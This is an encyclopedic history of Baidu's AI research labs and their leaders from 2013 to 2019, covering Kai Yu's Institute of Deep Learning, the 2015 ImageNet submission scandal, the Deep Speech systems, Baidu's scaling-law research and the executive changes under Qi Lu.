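# Baidu's AI research labs and their leaders, 2013 to 2019

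## Kai Yu and the Institute of Deep Learning, 2012 to 2015

Robin Li and Eric Xu founded Baidu, which runs China's leading search engine, in 2000. In January 2013 the company announced the Institute of Deep Learning (IDL), its first laboratory for deep learning, the kind of AI now used in chatbots, speech recognition and image search. In May 2014 it grouped the institute with two other laboratories under the name Baidu Research and hired Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist, to lead them. Most of the people who had led Baidu's AI work had left by the end of 2019.

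### Why a search company wanted deep learning

A neural network is a computer program made of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds the products, applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum and sends the result to the next layer. Engineers train the network on examples with known answers, such as labeled photographs. They measure the error in its output, adjust every weight slightly to reduce it, and repeat the process millions of times. Through training, the weights come to encode patterns, such as what a cat looks like, without anyone writing rules for them. Deep learning means training networks with many layers on large amounts of data.

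The idea behind deep learning was decades old by 2012, but big networks became practical only then, because of large image collections and graphics chips, which carry out many multiplications at once. That October, a network by Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto and two students won ImageNet, the best-known image recognition contest, with 83.6% accuracy, according to lecture slides by 胡 (2025).

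Baidu had commercial reasons to take an interest in deep learning. Most of its income came from advertising, so better predictions of which advertisements users would click could directly increase its revenue. Its users were also moving to phones, where people speak and take photographs as well as type. By 2014 some 83% of China's internet users went online with a mobile device, according to MIT Technology Review's *A Chinese Internet Giant Starts to Dream* (2014), and the shift had caught Baidu unprepared. Older software handled sound and images badly, and Baidu had an enormous stock of both.

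The people who held the main posts between 2013 and 2019 were:

- Robin Li, chief executive throughout and, from 2013, nominal head of the institute
- Kai Yu, executive head of the institute until June 2015
- Andrew Ng, chief scientist and head of Baidu Research, May 2014 to 2017
- Adam Coates, head of the Silicon Valley AI Lab, from 2014
- Zhang Tong, head of the Big Data Lab in Beijing in 2014
- Zhang Ya-Qin, president of Baidu, September 2014 to October 2019
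- Qi Lu, chief operating officer, 2017 to 2018
- Lin Yuanqing, a later head of the institute, who resigned in October 2017
- Wang Haifeng, Ng's successor from 2017

Tsinghua University's *Ya-Qin Zhang* gives the dates for Zhang Ya-Qin, and Dou's *Head of Baidu's Institute of Deep Learning Lin Yuanqing Confirms Departure* (2017) gives the date of Lin's resignation. Zhang Tong and Zhang Ya-Qin are different people. A speech researcher in Shanghai is also named Kai Yu but has no part in this history.

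### From NEC to Baidu

Yu studied at Nanjing University and received a doctorate in computer science in Munich in 2004. He worked at Siemens before joining NEC Labs America, the research arm of the Japanese electronics company NEC, in 2006. There he ran a department in California that worked on image recognition, and his team won the first ImageNet contest in 2010. In an interview on the investment firm Baillie Gifford's podcast, *Horizon Robotics*, Yu recalled that a headhunter called him in about 2011 to find someone to lead a new multimedia team at Baidu. He joined Baidu in April 2012. His website, *Kai Yu's Home Page*, gave his position there as deputy engineering director in charge of the multimedia department.

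The institute grew out of that department, so sources give different starting dates. *Demos of Deep Learning Technologies at Baidu IDL*, a notice for a research conference, dates the start of the work to July 2012, and MIT Technology Review also reports that Yu opened a lab in Beijing that summer. Baidu (2014) dated the institute's launch to 2013 in its press release on Ng's appointment. The team therefore worked for about half a year before it had the institute's name.

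Li took the title of head himself, but Yu ran the institute. In a March 2017 speech, reported in Huanqiu's *李彦宏:百度牵头组建深度学习国家队 向女排学习* (2017), Li explained that he did not know much about deep learning, but that having his name as head would attract people who did. Yu's biography in *The Youth Council (Honorary)*, from the Chinese science forum Future Forum, lists him as "executive head" of the institute and "executive president of Baidu Research". Since Ng led Baidu Research from May 2014, any such presidency must have ranked below him. The May 2014 reorganisation also renamed the institute the Beijing Deep Learning Lab, though the old name stayed in use. Yu does not seem to have resented the new arrangement, at least at first, since he was a friend of Ng's and had urged him to join.

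Yu also told the podcast that he convinced Li of the technology's importance with a set of demonstrations about six months after arriving. According to Yu, Li then wrote to the whole company that deep learning would change its business and that every technical team should learn it and talk to Yu. This account relies on Yu's memory of events more than ten years earlier, but it is consistent with Li's decision to put his own name to the institute.

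### The auction for Hinton's company

Before the institute had its name, Yu tried to hire Hinton. According to 胡's slides, he contacted Hinton in October 2012, shortly after the ImageNet result, and offered $1 million in research funds. In November Hinton replied that several companies were interested and that he would hold an auction. He was selling DNNresearch, a company with no product or business, whose three employees were Hinton and his students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever.

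The auction took place in December 2012, during a research conference at Lake Tahoe. The four bidders were Baidu, Google, Microsoft and DeepMind, then an independent start-up in London, according to a 3M company blog and Coinlive's *2012 180 days that changed the destiny of mankind*. Bidding opened at $12 million, according to Coinlive. 胡 writes that the companies bid by email without knowing who the other bidders were, and that each new offer had to add at least $1 million within an hour. At $44 million, with only Google and Baidu left, Hinton stopped the auction and chose Google.

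The sale to Google is beyond doubt, and *Geoffrey Hinton and Jeff Dean in Conversation* (Jacobs, 2025) introduces a 2025 interview in which Hinton discussed the auction publicly. Baidu's part in the auction rests on later retellings that may well share a single source, so their agreement on the four names and on $44 million is weaker evidence than it seems. 3M reports that Google paid $44 million, while 胡 gives that figure for the end of the bidding but $50 million for the completed purchase in March 2013. The lower figure is the safer one for the auction itself. If Baidu did stay in until the end, it was willing to pay roughly forty times Yu's first offer for three people, before its own laboratory officially existed.

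### What the laboratory put into products

Baidu first applied deep learning to voice search, in November 2012, four months after Yu's lab opened. MIT Technology Review reported that recognition errors fell by a quarter, so a system that had got 20 words in 100 wrong would now get 15 wrong. Deep learning also cut errors in reading printed characters by almost a third, which helped Baidu's translation app with text such as restaurant menus. In advertising, a neural network learned which features of an advertisement drew clicks and used them to choose which advertisement to show and when, so that Baidu could charge more. Li told investors in April 2014 that the technology had helped to lift revenue and profit in the first quarter.

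These results are the best evidence available for the period because a journalist from outside the company gathered them, but the numbers came from Baidu and nobody else measured them. The evidence for image search is even weaker. In an interview for The Next Web's *How ‘China’s Google’ Baidu uses deep learning to make your phone smarter* (2014), Yu cited an internal comparison in which Baidu recognised images better than Google in 68% of cases, worse in 14% and equally well in 18%. He did not explain who had chosen the images or judged the answers. At conferences he liked to show a search for pictures similar to one of a dog with a bow on its head, where Baidu found dogs and Google mostly found scantily clad women. MIT Technology Review called such comparisons cherry-picked.

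Yu also started Baidu's work on self-driving cars. His biographies at the World Economic Forum's *Yu Kai* and at IT World Canada date the project to 2013, and the Canadian one adds that it was the first in China. The two texts share whole phrases, including the claim that his team "unprecedentedly" won Baidu's highest award three times, so both probably come from Yu or his company. Reporters confirm part of this account. By August 2014, both MIT Technology Review and The Next Web knew of the project, and The Next Web described a car that kept its steering wheel but could drive without a driver. Ma and Ouynag (2016), in *Ex Baidu deep learning chief sees future in AI*, also wrote that Yu had been in charge of it. The starting year and the claim to have been first in China come only from Yu's own account, as does the statement in the Future Forum biography that he founded PaddlePaddle, Baidu's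 software for building neural networks.

### The ImageNet affair

In 2015 a team at the institute broke the rules of the ImageNet challenge, a contest Yu had once won. Each entrant's program sorts 100,000 test photographs into 1,000 categories. It may make five guesses for each photograph, and its error rate is the share of photographs for which all five are wrong. Entrants train their programs on other photographs, for which they have the answers. The organisers keep the answers for the test photographs on their server and tell each team only its score. Matthew Zeiler, who ran the AI company Clarifai, explained in Engadget's *Baidu caught gaming recent supercomputer performance test* (2015) that this is because anyone who knows the test set can tune a program to it.

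By early 2015 the leading companies were fractions of a percentage point apart. AIwire's *Ex-Baidu Researcher Ren Wu Denies Wrongdoing* (2015) lists the results:

| Company | Date of result | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Baidu | Early 2015 | 5.98% |
| Microsoft | 6 February 2015 | 4.94% |
| Google | 11 February 2015 | 4.8% |
| Baidu | 11 May 2015 | 4.58% |

The usual estimate for humans was 5.1%. Baidu's May figure was the best yet. It came from the Heterogeneous Computing team, five people led by Ren Wu, a distinguished scientist at the institute who had built a supercomputer for the purpose.

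Three days later the organisers noticed unusual activity in their records. ImageNet (2015) reported that the team had used at least 30 accounts to submit results at least 200 times between 28 November 2014 and 13 May 2015. The limit was two submissions a week, or 48 over those 24 weeks. The team had submitted more than 40 times in five days in March.

The organisers explained that extra submissions inflate a score in two ways. A team can enter many nearly identical versions of a program and report whichever happens to score best. It can also use the test scores to guide its design decisions, so that the program gradually fits the test photographs rather than photographs in general.

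A rough calculation shows how much repeated testing could lower a program's measured error rate by luck alone. If the true error rate is p, the rate measured on n photographs has a standard error of √(p(1−p)/n). With p at 4.6% and n at 100,000, that is about 0.07 percentage points. The best of 200 independent tries would, on average, be about 2.75 standard errors below the true rate, or 0.18 points. Baidu's lead over Google was 0.22 points. Similar programs fail on mostly the same photographs, so the real gain from picking the best one would have been smaller than 0.18 points, but design decisions based on the test results would have added to it. The organisers described a "small but potentially significant advantage", which could have decided first place when the results were this close.

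The contest's organisers ruled that Baidu's results were not comparable with anyone else's and asked the company not to use the server or enter the contest for 12 months. Wu apologised for a "mistake". In June Baidu dismissed the team's leader after an inquiry found that he had directed junior engineers to exceed the limit. The company did not name him, but VentureBeat's *Baidu fires researcher who told subordinates to break rules* confirmed that it was Wu.

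Wu denied cheating and told AIwire that his management had requested the apology. He said the limit applied to each person, not each team, so five authors could make about 260 submissions in half a year (5 × 2 × 26). The rule as he quoted it, "you cannot make more than 2 submissions per week", can be read that way. But five people do not need 30 accounts, and even under his reading the team could have made only ten submissions in that week in March, not 40. He conceded that the team had twice exceeded ten in a week. His reading also ignores the purpose of the rule, since a team that pools its scores learns just as much about the test whichever member submits.

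A letter to staff under Ng's name, which an anonymous user reposted online as from Baidu (2015), gives more detail about how it happened. Its wording is close enough to the company's public statement to make it credible. According to the letter, some of the junior engineers had heard that other organisations kept several accounts. They specialised in computer systems rather than image recognition and did not understand the danger of fitting a program to its test, and nobody senior with the relevant knowledge had corrected them. Ng moved the four remaining engineers to another manager and set up a panel of senior scientists with whom staff could raise such concerns in confidence.

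### Yu's departure and Horizon Robotics

Yu left Baidu in the same month, June 2015. His explanation concerns hardware, not the contest. He said on the podcast that the computers in the boot of Baidu's test car were a mess of cables and used a lot of power, and that the car had to stop and cool down after half an hour on the road. He wanted to design a chip for the job and fit the whole system in a small box. Baidu's executives, he said, thought in terms of software and considered hardware investments slow to pay off. So he founded Horizon Robotics to build the chips himself.

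Yu is the only source for the refusal, and he described it as a founder speaking to investors. The motive he gave, at least, dates from Horizon Robotics' early days. In 2016, Ma and Ouyang reported the same plan to make chips and operating systems for AI, and noted that Yu had left just before Baidu began testing its car on the road. In his founding statement, which Horizon Robotics still displays in *Journey Together*, Yu said he hoped to build the "Wintel" of robots, a reference to the pairing of Microsoft's Windows with Intel's chips that once dominated personal computers.

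Horizon now supplies more than half of the driver-assistance systems in Chinese-brand cars, and its revenue rose 32.9% to 2.055 billion yuan in the first half of 2026 (杨, *地平线机器人 2026 年上半年归母净利润 37.84 亿元，同比扭亏为盈*, 2026). It still loses money on its operations, with an adjusted loss of 1.67 billion yuan for the half-year (METROHK, *地平線半年轉賺37.8億，收入增33%*, 2026). Yu hopes it will break even in 2028 (Caixin, *上半年地平线亏损同比扩大 创始人称力争2028年实现盈亏平衡*, 2026). He chairs the board, and Zhang Ya-Qin, Baidu's former president, is an independent director.

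## Andrew Ng, Adam Coates and the Silicon Valley AI Lab, 2014 to 2017

Baidu announced Andrew Ng's appointment on 16 May 2014, at the opening of a research and development centre in Sunnyvale, California. The centre housed the new Silicon Valley AI Lab (SVAIL), which Ng was to oversee along with the two Beijing labs. Ng was already famous in the field. In 2011 he had helped to set up the deep learning project Google Brain, whose network of a billion connections learned to recognise cats from 10 million unlabelled YouTube images. He had also co-founded the online education company Coursera and stayed on as its chairman while on leave from Stanford.

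### Ng's plans and Coates's lab

According to *Anthropic创始人，到底在“百度”经历了什么？* (成, 2026), Kai Yu made his case to Ng in a Starbucks in Mountain View in April 2014, and Ng joined after more than half a year of persuasion. These details cannot both be right, since Baidu announced the appointment in May.

Ng praised Baidu's "long term vision and deep commitment" in the announcement. He told MIT Technology Review that he would choose projects that could significantly affect the lives of at least 100 million people, and that difficult technology gave a company a more lasting base than fashionable apps did.

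Baidu planned to invest $300 million over five years in SVAIL and a development office on the same floor. The San Jose Mercury News's *China's Baidu scores artificial-intelligence coup, hires Andrew Ng* (2014) gives the same sum and adds that the site would have up to 200 employees. Big Technology (2025), a technology newsletter, gives a budget of $100 million for Ng's research and its use in products. The smaller figure may leave out the development office. Both figures are budgets and don't show what Baidu actually spent.

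Ng wanted 70 researchers and engineers at SVAIL by the end of 2015. Baidu also hoped he would attract people from outside China. A former Baidu director told MIT Technology Review that a small lab the company had opened in Silicon Valley in 2013 had about 30 senior engineers and scientists, all Chinese. Ng's early recruits included Bryan Catanzaro, a graphics chip specialist who came from Nvidia.

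Adam Coates, then 32, ran SVAIL. He had worked with Ng since 2002, when Coates was a Stanford student who flew remote-controlled helicopters and Ng was trying to make them fly autonomously. In 2013 Coates led a Stanford team that roughly matched the Google Brain network with $20,000 of ordinary graphics chips, a fiftieth of the original cost. This experience was useful at Baidu, where training a speech recognition model could take a week or more and Ng wanted to halve that time.

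Coates and Ng said in 2014 that their main goal was software that could learn without labeled examples, much as a child does. But the lab became known for work that relied on labeled examples, using more computing power to learn from thousands of hours of speech that people had transcribed.

### How Deep Speech worked

In 2014 most speech recognition systems were chains of separate parts. One part turned sound into carefully chosen measurements, another estimated which phonemes (the basic sounds of a language) these represented, a dictionary turned the phonemes into words, and a language model selected the most likely sentence. Specialists tuned each part. In *Deep Speech* (2014), Hannun, Case and colleagues, including Coates and Ng, replaced most of the chain with one neural network that turned sound directly into letters, an approach called end-to-end speech recognition.

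The network's input is a spectrogram, a record of how much power the sound has at each frequency from moment to moment. The program measures a window of 20 milliseconds, moves forward by 10 milliseconds and measures again, so one second of speech gives about 100 slices. The first three of the network's five hidden layers process each slice separately, though the first also sees up to nine slices on either side. The fourth layer is recurrent: its result for one slice feeds into its calculation for the next, so it can use context. One half of it runs forwards through the recording and the other half runs backwards:

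f(t) = g(W·h(t) + U·f(t−1) + b)

r(t) = g(W·h(t) + V·r(t+1) + b)

Here h(t) is the third layer's output for slice t, f and r are the forward and backward results, and W, U, V and b are numbers that the network learns. The function g changes negative values to zero and values above 20 to 20. The fifth layer takes the sum of f(t) and r(t) as its input. The output layer uses the fifth layer's result to calculate a probability for each of 29 symbols: the 26 letters, a space, an apostrophe and a "blank", which stands for no new letter.

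To train the network, the team needed to measure its errors, but a transcript shows only which letters belong to a recording, not when they occur. Connectionist temporal classification (CTC), a method that Alex Graves and colleagues published in 2006, solves this by considering every possible timing. The network assigns one symbol to each slice, and a simple rule turns the resulting string into text: merge repeated letters, then delete the blanks. If a recording had only three slices, five strings would produce the word "at": aat, att, _at, a_t and at_, where _ is the blank. The probability of each string is the product of the probabilities of its three symbols, and the probability of "at" is the sum for all five strings. In general:

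P(text | sound) = Σ p(s₁)·p(s₂)·…·p(s_T)

The sum covers every string s₁…s_T that turns into the text, where T is the number of slices. The training error, or loss, is −log P, and as training reduces it, the network learns the timing by itself. The blank also separates double letters, so that "hello" does not turn into "helo".

The network's raw output contained plausible misspellings, such as "bostin" for Boston. To correct them, Hannun and colleagues added a language model trained on 220 million phrases. The program searched for the text c with the highest score:

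Q(c) = log P(c | sound) + λ·log P_LM(c) + μ·(number of words in c)

P_LM is the probability the language model assigns to the text, and the team tuned λ and μ on separate data. Deep Speech was therefore not completely end-to-end, but it needed no phonemes or pronunciation dictionary.

### Noise, graphics chips and the first results

Baidu collected 5,000 hours of English from 9,600 people reading aloud and added about 2,400 hours from public collections. Few of these recordings had the background noise of a car or a café, so the team mixed noise into them. They layered many short clips from public videos, because the network could have memorised ten hours of repeated noise and subtracted it. They rejected clips whose frequencies did not resemble real background noise. With new noise added on each pass through the data, the network trained on over 100,000 hours of different audio. Some speakers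 also read while noise played in their headphones, because people change their voices in loud places.

The team trained two networks on the same 5,000 hours of speech, one with the added noise and one without. On 100 noisy recordings, the network trained with added noise had a word error rate of 22.6%, compared with 28.7% for the other. On clean recordings, their error rates were almost equal.

The network had almost 5 billion connections for a typical recording, so the team divided the training among several graphics chips. Each chip could process a different batch of recordings, and the chips then combined their adjustments to the weights. The team also split each recording in half. One chip ran the forward calculation on the first half while another ran the backward calculation on the second, and then they exchanged results and swapped roles. One pass through 2,300 hours of speech took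 a few hours.

Deep Speech had a word error rate of 16.0% on the full Switchboard Hub5'00 test, a standard collection of English telephone conversations. The best earlier published result was 18.4%. Much of the improvement came from more training data. Deep Speech scored 25.9% when trained on only 300 hours of speech, and 16.0% when trained on 2,300 hours with the outputs of four networks averaged. The fairest comparison is probably with an older type of system trained on 2,000 hours, which scored 19.9%.

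The record also applied only to the full test. Deep Speech had an error rate of 19.3% on the harder half of the test, which implies about 12.7% on the easier half, where another system had already reached 10.4%.

Hannun and colleagues also compared Deep Speech with products from Apple, Google, Microsoft and the start-up wit.ai. On noisy speech, Deep Speech had an error rate of 19.1%, against 30.5% for Google, the best of the others. However, the test was Baidu's own, with ten speakers, and the final results covered only 82 noisy recordings. On clean speech, Deep Speech and Google were nearly equal, at 6.56% and 6.64%.

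### Deep Speech 2 and the comparison with people

A year later, Amodei, Anubhai and colleagues (2015) showed in *Deep Speech 2* that nearly the same system could learn both English and Mandarin. They trained it on 11,940 hours of English and 9,400 hours of Mandarin. For Mandarin, the network chose directly among about 6,000 Chinese characters instead of letters. The best English network had 11 layers and 100 million adjustable weights. On a varied English test of 3,300 recordings, Baidu's error rate fell from 24.0% to 13.6%.

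The team trained each network on 8 or 16 graphics chips and rewrote much of the software that moved data between them. These changes made training seven times faster than with the first system. A network that would have taken three to six weeks to train on one chip took three to five days, so the researchers could test many more designs.

To compare the system with people, Baidu paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to transcribe the English tests. Two people transcribed each clip of about five seconds, and Baidu counted the better attempt. Some of the word error rates were:

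| English test | Deep Speech 2 | People |
|---|---|---|
| News articles read aloud (1992 set) | 3.60% | 5.03% |
| News articles read aloud (1993 set) | 4.98% | 8.08% |
| Audiobooks, clear recordings | 5.33% | 5.83% |
| Audiobooks, harder recordings | 13.25% | 12.69% |
| American and Canadian accents | 7.55% | 4.85% |
| Indian accents | 22.44% | 22.15% |
| Real background noise | 21.79% | 11.84% |

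Deep Speech 2 did better than the paid workers on clear, read speech, but made almost twice as many errors as they did in real noise. The accent tests had 1,024 recordings for each group, and the noise test had 1,320. The workers were not professional transcribers. Most of them lived in the United States, which may explain why they did badly with Indian accents.

The Mandarin comparison was smaller. On 100 short utterances resembling voice searches, Deep Speech 2 got 3.7% of the characters wrong, and five people working together got 4.0% wrong. If the utterances averaged ten characters, the difference was about three characters out of 1,000, too few to show which was better. On 250 other utterances, the system's error rate of 5.7% was clearly better than one person's 9.7%, but a single person's result is weak evidence about Mandarin speakers in general.

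Transformers, a type of network that Google researchers introduced in 2017, have since largely replaced recurrent networks like these in speech recognition and are trained on far more audio.

### The rivalry with Baidu's own speech team

It is less clear how much the research improved Baidu's products. Amodei and colleagues described a faster version of Deep Speech for live use, which got 6.10% of Mandarin characters wrong, against 5.81% for the research version. However, 成 writes that Deep Speech never replaced Baidu's existing speech system on a large scale. That system belonged to Jia Lei's team in the search division, which had years of recordings from real users.

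According to 成, Jia's system narrowly won an internal test between the two teams. Ng then reportedly complained to senior management that the other team's data had problems. Management put the speech team under Ng, and Jia left the company, though he later returned.

Most of this comes from unnamed insiders, and 成 makes at least one mistake about the research, listing Dario Amodei as a member of the first Deep Speech team. Hannun and colleagues thanked him only for helpful conversations. They also thanked Jia for advice and support throughout the project, and the second Deep Speech team thanked Baidu's speech group for help with data. The two sides therefore cooperated at least some of the time during the Deep Speech work.

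### Scaling laws

Amodei and colleagues also tested how much an English speech system gained from more data. Its word error rate was 29.2% with 120 hours of training speech, 13.8% with 1,200 hours and 8.5% with 12,000 hours. They described this as a power law in which ten times the data cuts the error by about 40%. The fit was rough, since the first tenfold increase cut the error by 53% and only the second matched the 40% figure.

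Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically*, studied the question much more thoroughly at Baidu Research. They covered four fields: translation, language modelling (predicting the next word or character), image recognition and speech recognition. For each, they took a leading type of network and trained versions of it on small, randomly chosen parts of a dataset, roughly doubling the amount each time. At each step they searched for the network size that gave the lowest error on examples outside the training data. The experiments used about 50 years of computing time on a single graphics chip, spread over many chips. In all four fields the error followed the same kind of formula:

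error ≈ α·m^β

Here m is the number of training examples, α depends on the task and the network, and β is a negative number that sets how fast the error falls. Taking logarithms gives log(error) ≈ log α + β·log m, so the results form a straight line with slope β on logarithmic axes. Ten times the data multiplies the error by 10^β, which cuts it by 15% if β is −0.07 and by 55% if β is −0.35. Halving the error takes about 20,000 times the data in the first case and about seven times in the second.

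| Task and measure of error | Fitted β | Cut in error from ten times the data |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting words (prediction loss) | −0.066 | 14% |
| Predicting characters (prediction loss) | −0.094 | 19% |
| Translation (wrong word pieces) | −0.128 | 26% |
| Speech (wrong characters) | −0.299 | 50% |
| Images (first guess wrong) | −0.309 | 51% |
| Images (all five guesses wrong) | −0.488 | 67% |

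Earlier theory had mostly predicted an exponent β of −0.5 or −1, so error fell more slowly with added data than expected, especially for text. Better designs lowered the multiplier α but did not seem to change β. For example, two quite different kinds of network for predicting words had almost the same β. Hestness and colleagues concluded that researchers could test ideas on small datasets and then predict the gains from more data and computing power.

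The formula does not hold with very little data, when the networks could only guess. At some point errors in the data must also stop further progress, though none of the real tasks reached that point. The largest networks did somewhat worse than the line predicted, which Hestness and colleagues attributed to the difficulty of training them. The translation figure is partly a projection.

### Did Baidu find scaling laws before OpenAI?

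People usually credit scaling laws to OpenAI's *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, published in January 2020. Dario Amodei, who had worked at SVAIL and later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, was a co-author. He had joined Baidu in November 2014 from cancer research at Stanford. Greg Diamos, an early member of the lab, told Big Technology that the team was unsure about hiring a biologist until he read Amodei's code. *Deep Speech 2* lists Amodei first among its 34 authors only because the names are in alphabetical order.

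In a 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, Dario Amodei recalled noticing at Baidu that speech systems kept improving with more data, larger networks and longer training. "I didn't measure things precisely in those days," he said, and at first he thought the pattern might hold only for speech. He said the first paper to show it for language came out in early 2020. The South China Morning Post then reported on a renewed debate about whether Baidu had been first.

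Judging by published work, Baidu was first to show the pattern across several fields. Hestness and colleagues published power laws for language more than two years before OpenAI's paper, which cites their work. The Baidu team also measured how large a network should be for a given amount of data. OpenAI went further by measuring how error depended on network size, data and computing power, and by using the results to work out how best to divide a fixed amount of computing power between a larger network and more training. This work made scaling laws a practical guide to building large language models.

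Others had described the basic pattern before Baidu did. Hestness and colleagues cite theoretical work from the early 1990s that predicted power laws, and a 2001 study by Michele Banko and Eric Brill that appeared to find one in a language task. Amodei says he had only an informal impression, so his memories do not move Baidu's claim back to 2014, but they do suggest that he took the idea with him to OpenAI. Within Baidu, the link is Diamos, who worked on both speech systems and the 2017 study.

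### The departures of Ng and Coates

According to 王's *百度最狠前员工* (2026), Amodei left Baidu at the end of 2015. He went to Google Brain and then OpenAI. Big Technology links his departure to a wider collapse, reporting that Baidu's managers fought over control of the increasingly valuable AI work, that interference by powerful people in China drove researchers away and that "the lab fell apart". Ng declined to comment. Big Technology's account seems to compress the timing. It puts the collapse before OpenAI's founding in December 2015, but SVAIL published *Deep Speech 2* that month and Ng stayed for more than another year.

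Ng announced his resignation in March 2017, two months after Qi Lu arrived as chief operating officer. The AI Group then had about 1,300 people in Beijing, Shenzhen, Shanghai and Sunnyvale, and expected to hire several hundred more that year. In his public statement, Ng wrote that Baidu's AI team would continue to do well and that he wanted to help bring AI to the rest of society, where he saw opportunities for new companies and further research.

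成 reports that when Baidu dismissed Ren Wu, some people in the industry thought Ng had used the ImageNet affair to get rid of a rival. 成 also reports that some people inside Baidu had opposed Ng's choice of Lin Yuanqing to run the deep learning institute. These reports make friction likely, but they do not show that it caused Ng's resignation.

A few months after Ng left, Baidu merged SVAIL into its self-driving and other departments, according to 成. Coates also left Baidu, but neither 成 nor 王 gives a date or a reason. 王 says he later ran AI at Apple.

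## Qi Lu, Zhang Ya-Qin and the succession after Ng, 2017 to 2019

Qi Lu joined Baidu two months before Ng resigned and had much wider powers than Ng. Baidu made him chief operating officer and group president on 16 January 2017, with authority over technology, products, sales, marketing and daily operations (Baidu, 2017). He had run search and advertising technology at Yahoo, then online services and later the Office business at Microsoft. Lu told staff that Robin Li had put him in charge of "the business of his entire company", according to Liu's *Baidu President Lu Qi to Step Down for Personal Reasons* (2018).

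Baidu's business was in trouble. A student had died of cancer after a sponsored search result led him to an expensive and questionable treatment, as Simonite (2017) recounts in *The President of Search Giant Baidu Has Global Plans*. Regulators then restricted medical advertising, and rivals such as Tencent were taking customers. Baidu's advertising revenue grew by 32% in 2015 but by less than 1% in 2016, according to the company's *Form 20-F*, its annual report to US regulators.

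### Who controlled AI

Zhang Ya-Qin had been a president of Baidu since September 2014. Before that, he led Microsoft's Asia-Pacific research and development organization, which had more than 3,000 scientists and engineers. Baidu put him in charge of new business, reporting to Li (Baidu, 2014), while Ng ran the laboratories. By the time Lu arrived, Zhang was responsible for technology, emerging business and global operations, according to the South China Morning Post's *China's Baidu hires Microsoft artificial intelligence expert as its new COO*. These duties overlapped with Lu's, and Zhang came to report to Lu.

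In March 2017, Baidu merged its three car units into an Intelligent Driving Group headed by Lu, as the South China Morning Post reported in *China’s Baidu names Lu Qi as head of new intelligent driving unit*. Wang Jing, who had run the self-driving unit, gave up the post for "personal and family reasons" and soon left to start his own driverless-car company. Ng resigned later in March, and Wang Haifeng, a specialist in language processing, took over the AI Group. Zhang became head of Baidu's US research arm the same month, according to Shen (2019).

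Li stepped back from daily management. In a 2018 interview in Pandaily's *Robin Li*, he said this had given him time for things that were important but not urgent. He still believed founders ran companies better than professional managers, but thought Lu was different because Lu treated Baidu as "his baby".

The arrangement ended when Lu left in 2018. The account below of who reported to whom comes mainly from KrASIA's *Baidu lost its top AI expert LU Qi*, which draws on interviews by the Chinese technology site 36Kr.

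| Period | Robin Li | Qi Lu | Zhang Ya-Qin | AI research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2014 to January 2017 | Chief executive | Not yet at Baidu | New business, later technology and global operations | Ng |
| March 2017 to May 2018 | Strategy and the news feed | Almost all operations, including self-driving and the voice assistant | US research, cloud computing, chips and quantum computing | Wang Haifeng, reporting to Lu |
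| May 2018 to October 2019 | Direct control of AI, search and the voice assistant | No executive post from July 2018 | Self-driving added to his other duties | Wang Haifeng, reporting to Li |

### "All in AI"

Lu called his strategy "All in AI" and began by cutting other businesses. Fortune (2017) reported that in February 2017 Baidu moved parts of its medical team into AI and search and closed its other health units. Later that year it disposed of its mobile games business and its food delivery business, Baidu Deliveries. The chief financial officer explained in Baidu's *Form 6-K* (2017) that the company wanted to free money and management attention for AI. Lu also handled the stock market listing of Baidu's video service, iQiyi, though Baidu planned to keep control of it.

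Baidu's two main AI products were Apollo, a self-driving platform, and DuerOS, a voice assistant. Lu wanted other manufacturers to build products on this software, as phone makers do with Google's Android, which would make Baidu less dependent on advertising. Apollo's software was open source, so carmakers could use and change it freely.

By early 2018, according to Baidu, Apollo had more than 90 partners and 165,000 lines of code, and version 2.0 could handle simple city roads. The company planned a fund of 10 billion yuan ($1.5 billion) for self-driving investments. It had committed $100 million to the electric car maker NextEV, according to TechNode (2017). DuerOS had more than 130 partners, who were building over 50 products such as speakers and televisions. More than 7,000 developers had signed up to write voice functions for DuerOS, but the platform had released only a little over 100.

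Carmakers had ambitious plans for Apollo. King Long planned to produce Level 4 buses, which need no driver within a set area, by July 2018. BAIC planned Level 3 cars, which drive themselves but sometimes need a person to take over, for about 2019 and Level 4 cars for about 2021. Chery and BYD planned Level 3 cars for 2020. All of these dates except the one for the buses were well after Lu's departure, so the partnerships show carmakers' interest in Apollo but not that it worked as a business.

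Baidu's finances did improve in 2017:

| Billion yuan | 2016 | 2017 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 70.5 | 84.8 | +20% |
| Advertising revenue | 64.5 | 73.1 | +13% |
| Research and development | 10.2 | 12.9 | +27% |
| Selling and administration | 15.1 | 13.1 | −13% |
| Operating profit | 10.0 | 15.7 | +56% |

AI products probably explain little of this. Advertising still brought in 86% of revenue, and part of its growth was a recovery from the bad year before. The South China Morning Post's *Baidu star’s surprising exit casts doubt on company’s ambitions in artificial intelligence* reports that analysts credited Lu with the revival, but largely because of news feed advertising. The fall in selling and administrative costs equaled about a third of the rise in operating profit, so Lu's cuts may have mattered as much as anything he built. AI did help indirectly, since Baidu used it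 to keep people in its main app longer.

The accounts also show less of a shift towards research than the slogan suggests. Research and development took 15.3% of revenue in 2015, 14.4% in 2016 and 15.2% in 2017. These figures cover all of Baidu's research and development, so they might not reveal a move from other work to AI. But Baidu's spending on content, much of it for iQiyi's videos, rose by 5.5 billion yuan in 2017, twice the rise in research spending.

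### Lu's departure

On 18 May 2018, Baidu (2018) announced that Lu would give up his executive post in July and remain only as vice chairman. Lu said personal and family reasons prevented him from working full-time in China. He planned to spend more time with his family in the United States and to work in research and investment.

Baidu's shares fell by about 9.5% that day, their sharpest fall in almost three years, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu Shares Sink After Key Executive Steps Aside* (2018). They were still more than 50% above their price when Lu was hired. By comparison, they had fallen by nearly 3% in the hours after Ng's resignation. Credit Suisse downgraded the stock, while analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence called Lu's departure a "bump" in Baidu's move to AI.

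Reporters soon offered other explanations. A person close to the matter told 36Kr that Lu had clashed with four senior managers over search advertising. In this account, Lu wanted to drop some advertisements in certain industries to protect Baidu's reputation, but the managers refused, even though this would have cost only a small part of the profit. Caixin Global cites reports that some insiders resented his reorganisation and open style. Lu held regular meetings where staff could question managers directly, and one employee asked him why all of Baidu's products were mediocre. Several middle managers had left in March 2018, and a person close to the company told KrASIA that Lu "had driven others away, then leaves".

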